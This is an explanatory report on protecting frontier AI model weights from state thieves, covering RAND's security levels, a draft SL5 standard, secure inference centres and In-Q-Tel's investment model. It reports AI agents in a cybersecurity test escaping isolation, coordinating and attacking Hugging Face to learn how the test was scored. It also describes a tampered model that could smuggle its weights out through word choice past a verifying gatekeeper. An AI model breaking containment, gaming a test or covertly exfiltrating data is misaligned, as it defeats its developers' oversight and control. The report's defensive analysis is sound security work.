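# What State Security Agencies' Startup Investments Imply for Securing Frontier AI

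## Model weights, their attackers and the ways states back startups

Intelligence and security agencies in the United States and Britain have put public money into technology startups since 1999, when the CIA funded the creation of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that brings commercial technology to US security agencies. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, later ran an accelerator, a fixed-term programme of advice and contacts for startups. The British government also set up a venture fund, the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF).

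The companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, now face the risk that foreign states will try to steal what they make, a problem state security agencies know well. Startups might supply some of the missing protection, and public investment might bring it sooner. Whether investment does so depends on what a thief would want and what the state's money buys. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from a US non-profit research organisation, provides much of the vocabulary for describing what a thief would want.

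### What a thief would take

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. Developers begin with an architecture, a fixed arrangement of calculations, and fill it with arbitrary numbers. They then run enormous amounts of text and other data through it, adjusting the numbers slightly each time to improve the outputs. The final numbers are the model weights. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, two of the RAND authors, said in an interview for SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* that a model may have billions or even trillions of weights, and that these hold everything it has learned from its data. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, takes up about 1,560 gigabytes, according to *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026). A two-terabyte drive from an ordinary shop can hold it.

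Copying a weight file leaves the original untouched, so the owner may never notice. The thief also avoids the cost of training, which is nearly all of the expense. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The thief still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, but many employees know the architecture, and an expert might work it out from the weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a stolen research idea is harder to use, because somebody still needs chips, data and engineers to turn it into a model, whereas a weight file is usable at once.

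An attacker who holds a model's weights could also strip out its safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field.

A copy is still not quite as good as the original, because it comes with no updates and serving it to millions of people takes many chips. Its value also fades because, as Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once somebody has demonstrated it. Hardware improves, algorithms get more efficient and knowledge spreads. Protection therefore mostly gains time, and a defence that holds for two years may be worth nearly as much as one that holds for ten.

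RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The two counts may differ because both leaks apparently began with people the developer had given access to. Neither count is very reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

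Weights are easiest to guard during training, when they stay in what *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes as a few tightly managed clusters of linked AI chips. To put the model into service, the developer copies a finished version onto many machines, often rented ones in another company's data centre, and keeps it in the chips' memory for as long as the service runs. Kimi K3, split evenly across 32 chips, takes up almost 49 gigabytes on each. The developer loads the weights from storage onto the chips again whenever it starts a new service, adds capacity or replaces a failed machine. *FlashBoot* (2026) aims to make loading faster in these cases, among others.

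The company's researchers and staff also use the model, and some customers run it on their own premises. RAND counted five environments that need protection: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet and customers' own sites. There are also unplanned copies, such as old backups or a file that a researcher meant to delete.

### Five attackers and five levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies. The team first defined five classes of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then listed ways to steal weights, which it called attack vectors. It included a vector if there was evidence that somebody had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several of them vouched for cases that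 remain secret. The list has 38 vectors in nine groups. They range from guessing passwords to seizing a data centre with soldiers, and include bribing employees and using a $180 USB cable that gives an outsider remote control of a computer.

The experts then scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. Those scores determined the security level, from SL1 to SL5, of each defence. If a crime syndicate could plausibly carry out an attack but a lone hacker could not, the defence against it belongs at SL3. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also done everything in SL1 and SL2. The table lists the attackers as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them, with one protection added at each level.

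| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources behind one operation | Example of a protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Logging in takes more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers and off laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
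| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state powers | Weights not in live service are on a network with no outside connection |

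RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

These are expert judgements, not measurements. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and agreed least about SL4 and SL5, where the stakes are highest. At those two levels, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

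Others adopted RAND's vocabulary anyway. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends protections roughly in line with RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, according to an undated commentary by ailabwatch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety plans. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) takes its name from the top of the scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers promise protection against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have promised nothing in public.

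Of the 38 attack vectors in RAND's analysis, eight are probably feasible only for state-level attackers. Most businesses do not expect such attackers and will not pay much to stop them, so private investors have little reason to fund the defences. This is probably the best argument for public money. However, according to the same analysis, strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another, since a thief who cannot break the encryption can bribe a cleaner or look for a forgotten backup. A startup usually sells one product, which closes a few of the 38 routes at most.

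### What the state pays and what it gets

Many startups fund their early years with venture capital, which is money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares. The investors expect most of the companies to disappoint and a few to earn enough to repay the whole fund. The money comes in rounds, and a seed round typically pays for a first working product. A Series A round, usually the next and larger one, pays for growth once the product has some users.

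Suppose the investors in a seed round value a company at £8 million and put in £2 million. The company is then worth £10 million and they own a fifth of it. If a state fund supplied £500,000 of the £2 million, it owns 5 per cent, which is a minority stake (less than half of the shares). The fund cannot outvote the founders, but the contract may still grant it regular accounts, a seat in board meetings or a veto over a sale to a foreign buyer.

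A state that buys shares in a company may lose its money or recover it at a profit. It gets early information about the company and its technology, and as much influence as the contract allows, but it does not automatically get anything it can use. The company gets cash that it never has to repay, and often an endorsement, because other investors may assume that an intelligence agency has examined the technology closely.

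An agency that wants a working tool can pay for product development instead. For instance, it might pay a company to make an existing program run on a classified network. The agency gets a version it can use and a say over the features, and the company gets income without giving up shares. But the company risks spending a year on features that no other customer wants. In-Q-Tel combines such contracts with buying shares.

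Accelerators are cheaper because the state pays mainly for mentors, staff time and office space over some weeks or months, and sometimes adds a small grant. It gets an early look at a batch of companies and their founders, but little control and rarely a finished product. The startups get advice from people who have dealt with serious attackers, introductions to customers, and a well-known name to mention in later pitches.

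Research funding suits problems that nobody can yet sell a solution to. The state pays grants or salaries, largely at universities, and gets findings, trained specialists and some influence over which problems researchers choose. A startup may take part and receive some of the money. More often it benefits later, by hiring the researchers or building on their published work, which competitors and foreign governments can also read.

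A state can also support a startup by buying its product. If it buys enough, it can shape the next version through its requirements, though it learns less about the company's finances than a shareholder would. A contract can be worth more to the company than an investment of the same size, because the company gives up no shares and the contract is evidence that a customer wants the product. But governments buy slowly, and the company can't use a secret customer as a reference.

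With any of these, observers can easily give the state too much credit. Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the public money. If private investors were ready to fill the £2 million round above, the state's £500,000 added little or nothing to the company's funds, however well the company did afterwards. It may still have added something else, such as a product that suits security agencies. To measure additionality, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the state's support, usually by comparing the companies with similar ones that got none. This is hard because a competent fund picks companies that were likely to succeed anyway.

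Security technology is often dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military or intelligence uses, or that it serves both defence and attack. A program that finds flaws in software, for example, can help the owner repair them or help an intruder get in. Intelligence agencies work on both defence and attack, so an agency that invests in such a program may want it for either purpose. RAND notes that the US government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a newly found flaw or keep it for its own operations.

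### From an investment to a protected model

A state's investment in a security startup makes an AI developer safer only if four conditions hold. The product must address a real attack on the developer, it must work, the developer must adopt it, and the developer must be able to trust the company that made it. If each condition had an independent 70 per cent chance of holding, all four would hold about 24 per cent of the time.

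RAND's list of attack vectors is a reasonable check on whether an attack is real, if one also considers who the attacker is. Better password software helps a lot against amateurs but little against an agency that has recruited one of the developer's engineers.

It is harder to tell from outside whether a product works. A security product that fails can leave its users worse off than before, because it often has privileged access to their systems. RAND's examples include Okta, which manages employee logins for other businesses. The hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Okta in 2022 through one of its suppliers, and RAND puts the number of companies exposed at 366. Fortinet sells equipment that lets staff connect securely to private networks, and attackers have exploited flaws in it within days of the company releasing a patch.

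Developers may not adopt a security product even when it is good. The SL4 and SL5 measures that slow down researchers were the most controversial among RAND's experts, and a developer racing its competitors may not accept the delay. Startups face a particular obstacle because RAND advises companies to buy established security products at SL1. The market is least open to startups at SL5, where developers most need new technology, because RAND wants hardware and software to come only from the developer itself or from an extremely reliable source. A company with a dozen employees and two years of history will struggle to qualify as one.

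State backing does not always make a supplier more trustworthy. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer of cipher machines, and weakened the devices it sold. Press reports allege that the US National Security Agency planted a backdoor, a deliberate hidden flaw, in the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. RAND lists both among its examples of real attacks. It also warns that an adversary can use an innocent-looking investment or grant to gain leverage over an AI company and later demand access. For that reason, its SL4 benchmark requires developers to vet their investors. A careful developer would also want to know who owns its suppliers.

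## What protecting AI systems from state attackers requires

Two documents from 2026 describe how an AI developer might reach SL5, the highest level on RAND's scale. One is a draft standard for everything a developer does with its most valuable models, and the other is a design for a data centre that only runs finished models. Readers can check a startup's product against both documents to see whether it would help against a state attacker.

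### A draft standard for the top level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, wrote the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which is still at version 0.1. The group's technical side has about 100 people from AI companies, government and the data centre industry. The acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), though they do not necessarily endorse the text.

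The US standards agency NIST publishes a long catalogue of security measures, called controls, that many high-security organisations already follow. The Task Force wrote extra guidance for 43 of these controls, in ten families. Eleven deal with separating systems and encrypting what passes between them, and nine with the supply chain. The other eight families cover access rights, software settings, device identity, buildings, insider threats, staff, purchasing and the integrity of code.

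A developer would need many more controls than these 43 to reach SL5. The Task Force began with them because they take longest to put in place. Radio shielding is hard to add to a finished building. Chip designers cannot add a security feature once a design has gone to the factory, so the developer has to persuade them to include it years earlier. Recruiting and vetting a trustworthy workforce is also slow.

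The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. No company has to accept SL5's restrictions today, but one that has not started building by then will not be able to choose SL5.

The target date rests partly on a forecast that AI will soon do most AI research. The standard is mainly meant for a company close to fully automating its research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. The Task Force argues that at that stage, a company earns more by using a model for internal research than by having it answer customers. This matters for the design because a company can accept cutting a model off from the internet much more easily if the model has no customers there. The standard therefore offers little to a company that wants to sell access to the same model.

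The protected network has no connection to any outside network. It contains smaller zones, called weight enclaves, which hold the only machines that can read the protected weights. Each enclave sits in one building. Every program must pass tests and be cryptographically signed before it runs in an enclave, so staff cannot write and run code there interactively. AI models that run their own experiments do so outside the enclaves, in confined environments on the wider network. Where that network links two buildings, the traffic passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic.

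The buildings follow the US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Nobody may bring in a wireless device. Two people with the highest level of vetting must be present at all times. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that a nearby receiver can sometimes turn back into data. The racks that process the weights therefore stand in enclosures that weaken those signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

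Other requirements cannot be met yet. AI chips sit in a server whose main processor controls much of what they do. Under the standard, a chip must block that server from accessing its memory, so that an attacker who takes over the server still cannot read the weights. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the main processor for this protection, and commercial chipmakers do not promise to stop physical attacks on the hardware.

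Vetting is another weak point. The standard has employees fill in a form modelled on the one for US security clearances, but a private company can check the answers only against sources it can legally use. The Task Force leaves open whether this can ever be enough without government help. The Task Force also lets a company's own chief security officer certify the building, and asks whether such a certificate is worth much. It is probably worth less than one from a government inspector, since the officer works for the company that wants to pass.

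The standard has no official force, but the US government has begun to study the same problem. The programme for a workshop at NIST (2026) lists talks on the SL5 standard and on a RAND standard for SL3. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the same month, compares the threats to AI data centres with existing defences and offers basic recommendations. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the draft carries out part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

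### One request through a secure data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a more limited facility, which would protect trained models and run them to answer questions (inference). Inference needs far fewer features than research does, so the designers can leave out features that attackers might otherwise exploit.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) listed the steps that a data centre carries out, cut every step and feature it could do without, and worked out what constraints the remaining ones needed. Their design is a custom-built centre with fixed software, no networking, tight limits on what anyone may carry in and very few people on site. Its users have to tolerate delays and interruptions. Comer and Young concluded that the usual approach, adding controls to a general-purpose system, has limited potential.

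The three main technical elements of RAND's design are partitions, one-way data links and formally verified protocols. Suppose an emergency planner asks which hospitals would lose power if a certain dam failed. One simple arrangement of these elements would handle the question as follows.

The question first reaches a receiving partition. Partitioning gives each job a separate part of the system, so an intruder who takes over one part does not automatically get the rest. The receiving machines hold no weights. They reduce the question to plain text of limited length and throw away everything else, because attachments and odd formatting are good places to hide malicious code.

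The text then crosses a data diode, a link that can carry data in only one direction, into the partition that holds the model. A common version is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. Even an intruder who controls every program on the model's side can't send anything back through it, because that side has no light source. Ordinary internet connections don't work over such a link because they need the receiver to confirm that each piece of data has arrived. Instead, the sender has to add extra data so that the receiver can repair errors by itself.

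The software that runs the model is fixed, so an attacker cannot install a new program on the machines. But the operators cannot install one quickly either. If somebody finds a serious flaw, the operators may have to take the service down until they have rebuilt the software.

A second diode points outwards to let the answer out. A small gatekeeper in front of it checks that the answer is plain text, belongs to a question somebody really asked, and is not too long. Formal verification is most useful for this gatekeeper. The engineers write down exactly what it must never do, such as release more than 4,000 characters for one question, then prove mathematically that its program cannot do so, whatever input it receives. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Such proofs are much easier for small programs, so RAND wants minimal components built for a single purpose.

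A proof guarantees only that the answer follows the rule being proved. If an attacker had tampered with the model, it might hide a few digits of its own weights in each answer, for instance through its choice between two synonyms. The gatekeeper would still let the answer through because it was well formed and the right length. The designers can make this route very narrow, but no arrangement of diodes can close it completely, because an answer that carries no information is useless to the planner.

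RAND thinks builders could construct such a centre today from proven technologies. But it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its judgement is based on the maturity of the parts rather than on a working building. RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the restrictions make them unsuitable for most other uses. The developer also has to train the model somewhere else, and a foreign state that copies the weights during training does not need to attack the secure centre.

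### How long a slow exit delays a thief

The SL5 standard relies on a narrow exit as well. It requires hardware that physically limits how much data can leave a weight enclave each second. The limit works even if every other defence has failed and nobody has noticed the theft. Its effect is easy to calculate. If a weight file has S bytes, each of 8 bits, and the exit lets through B bits per second, a thief who has the whole exit to himself needs

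t = 8S / B seconds.

Kimi K3, for example, is 1,560 gigabytes, or 12.48 trillion bits. The table shows how long a file of that size would take to transfer out. The last column shows how many people the same outbound connection could serve at once if each receives 50 tokens a second at four bytes per token.

| Outbound limit (bits per second) | Time to copy the file | Users served at once |
|---|---|---|
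| 10 billion | 21 minutes | 6.25 million |
| 100 million | 35 hours | 62,500 |
| 1 million | 144 days | 625 |
| 100,000 | Almost 4 years | 62 |
| 10,000 | About 40 years | 6 |

An attacker at SL5 may spend several years on one operation, so a delay of 144 days is not enough unless the company also has a good chance of noticing the theft. A delay of four years is much better, because by then the model will probably be so outdated that it's hardly worth stealing. But an exit that slow can serve only 62 people, which might be enough for a research team but is far too few for a public product.

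The theft could take more or less than 144 days. If legitimate answers always fill nine tenths of an exit of one million bits per second, the thief gets only the last tenth and needs almost four years. But if ten enclaves hold the same weights, each with its own exit, the thief can take a tenth of the file from each and finish in two weeks. Compressing the file to half its size would halve that time. A sensible limit therefore has to cover all the copies together.

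The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* does not yet set a number for how much data may leave the enclave. It assumes that the weights are much larger than anything that legitimately needs to leave, and accepts that a developer needs other controls if they are not. It also suggests ways to send less. For example, many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the enclave can delete the reasoning and release only the answer.

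The bandwidth limit makes some research harder. Developers increasingly want to train one model across several distant sites, which have to exchange large amounts of data. Under the standard, any data too large to send within the limit must travel on encrypted drives, and the Task Force admits that this may make such training infeasible. The drives also give a thief something new to steal. A bandwidth limit can't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, which is one reason the standard puts so much emphasis on doors and guards.

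### Where AI companies stand

AI companies do not usually publish which security level they have reached. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025), one of the leaders of the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most leading developers were just completing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few might have had some SL4 measures, and others were well below. The estimate was informal and is now 18 months old. A study from the same year, covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, found that neither the data centres nor the companies could keep a state-level attacker from stealing weights.

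The companies' promises are easier to check. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* examined their public commitments in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection, which is too little to stop a crime syndicate, for models that would substantially increase somebody's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measure or benchmark, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

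Anthropic has since delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. Its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed it by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main reasons are to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei says that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision.

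The delay is good evidence that Anthropic takes the problem seriously. It also shows that in autumn 2026 a leading AI company did not think its security was good enough for its next model. Outsiders still can't tell from the delay which attackers Anthropic could stop. Six weeks is enough time to remove old copies of the weights or restrict who can reach them, but far too little to build a shielded facility or get a new feature into a chip. The delay therefore cannot have brought the company much closer to meeting the SL5 requirements that take longest.

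Nevo gives two reasons to expect companies to provide less security than society needs. If somebody steals or tampers with a company's model, much of the harm falls on other people. And a company that spends heavily on security will fall behind competitors that don't. Anthropic acted alone, which counts a little against the second reason. But Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If six weeks matters that much, few companies will voluntarily accept the years of restrictions that SL5 involves.

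### What guarding the weights leaves open

Even perfect security for the weights would leave a foreign state other ways to catch up, such as stealing the ideas behind the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A state that steals a few years' worth of them could therefore get far more out of the chips it already has.

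Bandwidth limits do almost nothing to stop the theft of insights. A ten-kilobyte note explaining a new training method would pass through a connection limited to 100,000 bits per second in less than a second, and an engineer could explain the same method over dinner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights. The people they consulted thought several of the methods that exploit people, such as taking advantage of careless talk or poor internal procedures, were highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.

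Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main remedy is compartmentalisation, in which the company divides its research into parts and each employee sees only the parts they need. They define five insight security levels, which supplement the protections for weights. The two lowest levels are mostly good business practice. At the two highest, they expect shielded and isolated offices, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on travel and remote work. Some of these measures may need government help.

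An AI company probably couldn't work like that and stay competitive. Thiergart warned that the extreme compartmentalisation usual in US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity prohibitively. US security clearances also take too long for them, and a very large share of their technical staff are not US citizens. But Thiergart also mentioned a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip designs, and some loss of productivity is probably worth accepting to make such theft harder.

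Distillation lets a competitor copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from the developer's computers. The competitor sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A billion tokens of answers is only about four gigabytes of text, and a company that sells answers has to send them to its customers. The SL5 standard counts a model's outputs among the assets to protect, but it does so for models on a closed network that the public can't query.

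In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). How much the companies gained is in dispute. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Distillation is common and not inherently illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. If the US official is right, better protection against theft of model weights would have done little to preserve the American lead so far.

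The third gap is inside the company. AI developers now let AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) write code and run experiments on company computers. These agents have legitimate access, much as employees do. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

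The agents were apparently not after model weights, so the incident is weak evidence about whether an AI system would try to steal its own weights, but much stronger evidence that isolation can fail from within. That matters for the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, under which AI models would run their own experiments in confined environments. The first version has no measures specifically against AI systems that work against their developer, although the Task Force expects to add some. Many of the existing measures should still help. For example, a hardware limit on outgoing data slows a disloyal agent as much as a foreign spy.

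### Who can supply what

Nevo proposes that the US government lead a national sprint of two to three years towards SL5, coordinated by the White House. The NSA and its partners would share their techniques for finding flaws in large bodies of software. DARPA, the defence research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure programs and verify software mathematically. The Commerce Department would map the supply chains for AI hardware and software and look for places where an adversary could tamper with parts. Other agencies would design faster background checks for AI staff. Four times a year, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would run practice attacks on important AI systems, using secret software flaws, break-ins and deception. The sprint would also include government-owned secure data centres, costing tens of billions of dollars.

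Nevo's plan leaves open whether anyone would have to use the resulting tools. Like the Task Force, Nevo wants companies to have the option of SL5, and argues that developing the tools need not slow AI down. This makes the sprint more politically acceptable, but it doesn't solve the competitive problem Nevo describes, because a company could still decline to use tools that slow its researchers. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) go further in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, arguing that the security of these companies should not be a private business decision at all.

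*AI Security Priorities*, which draws on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, also ranks government tasks highly. It places a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first in importance, and better sharing of threat information second. Confidential computing, which runs programs in a protected area of the hardware that even the machine's operator cannot access, is fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights is eighth. A startup could plausibly build the last two, but it could not deter a foreign government.

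Irregular, a security startup, is already working on confidential computing and has published a paper with Anthropic on how to run AI models confidentially. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, which strongly recommends the technology for SL4 and SL5. *AI Security Priorities* has three authors who work for Irregular, and it discloses that several of its recommendations match services the company sells. RAND asked its reviewers to look for bias. This overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, but an investor should not treat experts' enthusiasm for a product as independent evidence that AI companies need it.

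Defending against some threats requires armed force. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Few private companies could defend a site against such an attack.

The table divides the main needs by who could meet them. The division is a matter of judgement, and a large AI company could build many of the startup products itself. An investment fund can directly address only the needs in the startup column. Most entries in the AI company column are decisions to accept cost or delay, which no supplier can make for the company.

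| Need | A startup could supply | Only the AI company can | Only a government can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software without exploitable flaws | Tools that find flaws, rewrite old code or prove that code is correct | Cut its own software down and run only signed programs near the weights | Share the methods its intelligence agencies use to audit software |
| Chips that keep weights secret | Confidential computing software and tamper detection | Demand security features from chipmakers years ahead | Release restricted anti-tamper technology |
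| Narrow exits for data | Data diodes and hardware that limits bandwidth | Decide what has to leave, and put up with slower work | Provide NSA-certified encryption devices for links between sites |
| Secure buildings | Sensors, shielding and access systems | Pay for the site and move its work there | Defend the site against military attack |
| Trustworthy staff | Monitoring tools and checks of private records | Limit access and require two people for sensitive actions | Check staff against records closed to private employers, and change employment law |
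| Realistic tests | Commercial break-in tests | Let the testers in and repair what they find | Attack with the secret tools and techniques of a state |
| Warning of attacks | Software that detects intruders | Report incidents promptly | Share classified intelligence and deter other states |
| Protection of research ideas | Tools that restrict who can open documents and messages | Divide up its research and enforce the divisions | Grant security clearances |
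| Defence against distillation | Software that spots suspicious accounts | Refuse or limit customers | Put diplomatic or legal pressure on foreign companies |
| Control of its own AI agents | Tools that monitor agents and manage their permissions | Decide what agents may do and reach | Make incident reports compulsory |

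## How In-Q-Tel invests for the CIA and other agencies

During the Cold War the CIA commissioned some of the most advanced machines of the day, including the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites. By the 1990s commercial companies were leading advances in information technology, and the agency felt left behind. In the CIA's own account, *In-Q-Tel*, Yannuzzi (2000) explains that the agency could not offer engineers shares in a fast-growing company and that few people in Silicon Valley knew what it needed.

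Ruth David, who had run the CIA's science and technology directorate, proposed a new kind of partnership with private companies. In 1998 a small CIA team spent four months trying the idea out on investors, executives and members of Congress. According to *The CIA's In-Q-Tel Model* (Molzahn, 2003), the team also looked at existing government models but rejected them, mainly because it doubted that any government body could react fast enough.

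Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, founded In-Q-Tel in February 1999, and the CIA gave it a first contract a month later. Sue Gordon, the CIA officer who got it running, says in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (German, 2025) that she insisted on the Q in the name, after the inventor who equips James Bond.

### A private company that works for government

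In-Q-Tel is a non-profit with its own board and chief executive, and the CIA owns no part of it. A five-year charter sets out the general terms of its relationship with the agency, and a shorter-term contract provides the money and describes the work. According to *In-Q-Tel, Strategic Investor for the CIA* (Smith, 2014), this contract was annual by 2014. The CIA does not approve individual deals and is supposed to judge In-Q-Tel by what it delivers, although Molzahn found that the two coordinated closely on business matters.

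The CIA also had to find a way around its own purchasing rules, because small companies often refuse government contracts over the cost of following federal rules. It borrowed a more flexible type of agreement that Congress had authorised for the Defense Department, freeing In-Q-Tel's partners from most of those rules. The startups can keep ownership of what they invent, while the CIA gets the right to use it for government purposes. A company that builds a security tool with In-Q-Tel's money can therefore sell the same tool to an AI developer.

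At first In-Q-Tel did only unclassified work in areas that also interested private companies. Yannuzzi promised that it would not start projects that the government would later classify, because startups would stop trusting it if it did. The CIA gave it four problem areas, one of which was information security. This included hardening systems, detecting intruders and monitoring how people use or misuse information, all of which an AI developer needs today to guard its weights.

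In-Q-Tel still wants its companies to have customers outside government, but it accepts a much smaller market than most venture investors would. Yan Zheng, then its chief of staff, told German that a company unlikely to produce a large return was acceptable if the government got a product. That is encouraging for defences against state attackers, because those defences have few private buyers.

One such product is the Molar Mic, a communicator that fits over a back tooth and costs more than $5,000. In-Q-Tel invested in it in 2009, and the chief executive of its maker told German that it would not exist without that investment. He also said he could not name his customers, so he cannot use them as references.

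### From a need to a purchase

In 2001, the CIA's list of problems for In-Q-Tel included secure mobile offices. We can illustrate In-Q-Tel's investment process with an imaginary startup whose software keeps the files on a stolen laptop unreadable.

In-Q-Tel's investment process begins with the In-Q-Tel Interface Center, an office inside the CIA that had 13 members when Molzahn described it. The office asks users across the agency what they need, ranks the answers and removes anything classified. If officers worry about losing laptops at a particular border, In-Q-Tel might therefore receive a general request for secure mobile offices. A startup can then work on the problem without a security clearance, but it may not learn details that would have changed its design.

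In-Q-Tel next looks for companies that could meet the need. In its early years it received about 600 business plans a year and funded about ten companies. Steve Bowsher, who joined in 2006 and is now chief executive, worried that it was choosing only among companies that applied, so he trained junior staff to search newspapers, blogs and newsletters for promising companies and call them. In-Q-Tel now examines roughly 1,000 companies a year.

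In-Q-Tel also writes up its research for the agencies, including its research on companies it turns down. Bowsher told German that a CIA science director valued these reports because new technology no longer surprised him. The reports may be nearly as useful as the investments to an agency that wants to know which AI security products exist.

If the laptop company looks promising, In-Q-Tel's technical staff examine it closely. One chief executive told an Air Force researcher in 2004 that a group of PhDs had sat in his office for two or three months, asking questions that no commercial customer had ever asked. In-Q-Tel also checks the company's finances. Other investors value In-Q-Tel's approval, and In-Q-Tel claims that they invest many times as much as it does. Its technical staff would probably notice if the company used weak encryption, but they are less likely to find a subtle flaw that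 an intelligence service might spend a year looking for.

The company then gets one of two kinds of deal described in In-Q-Tel's *our history*. A technology development agreement, typically worth between $500,000 and $3 million, pays for work that national security agencies need and gives them a licence. The other kind, worth $250,000 to $500,000, only buys shares and is mainly a way to watch a new technology. In both kinds, In-Q-Tel gets a small stake and a board observer, who can attend meetings but cannot vote. In 2001, only about half of its deals included shares.

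Suppose the laptop company gets $1.5 million to make its program run on the CIA's machines and to add a way to erase them remotely. In 2003 Molzahn put the usual upper limit for an investment at $2.5 million, which after inflation is more than today's $3 million. Three million dollars is enough for a dozen engineers to adapt a program over a year, but developing a new chip costs far more.

When the adapted program is ready, a CIA team pilots it for 12 to 18 months. Such pilots were hard to arrange at first. Up to six review boards had to approve new software or hardware before it went into a CIA system, and managers had little reason to spend their own budgets on an unproven product. The CIA therefore set up a separate fund to pay for pilots.

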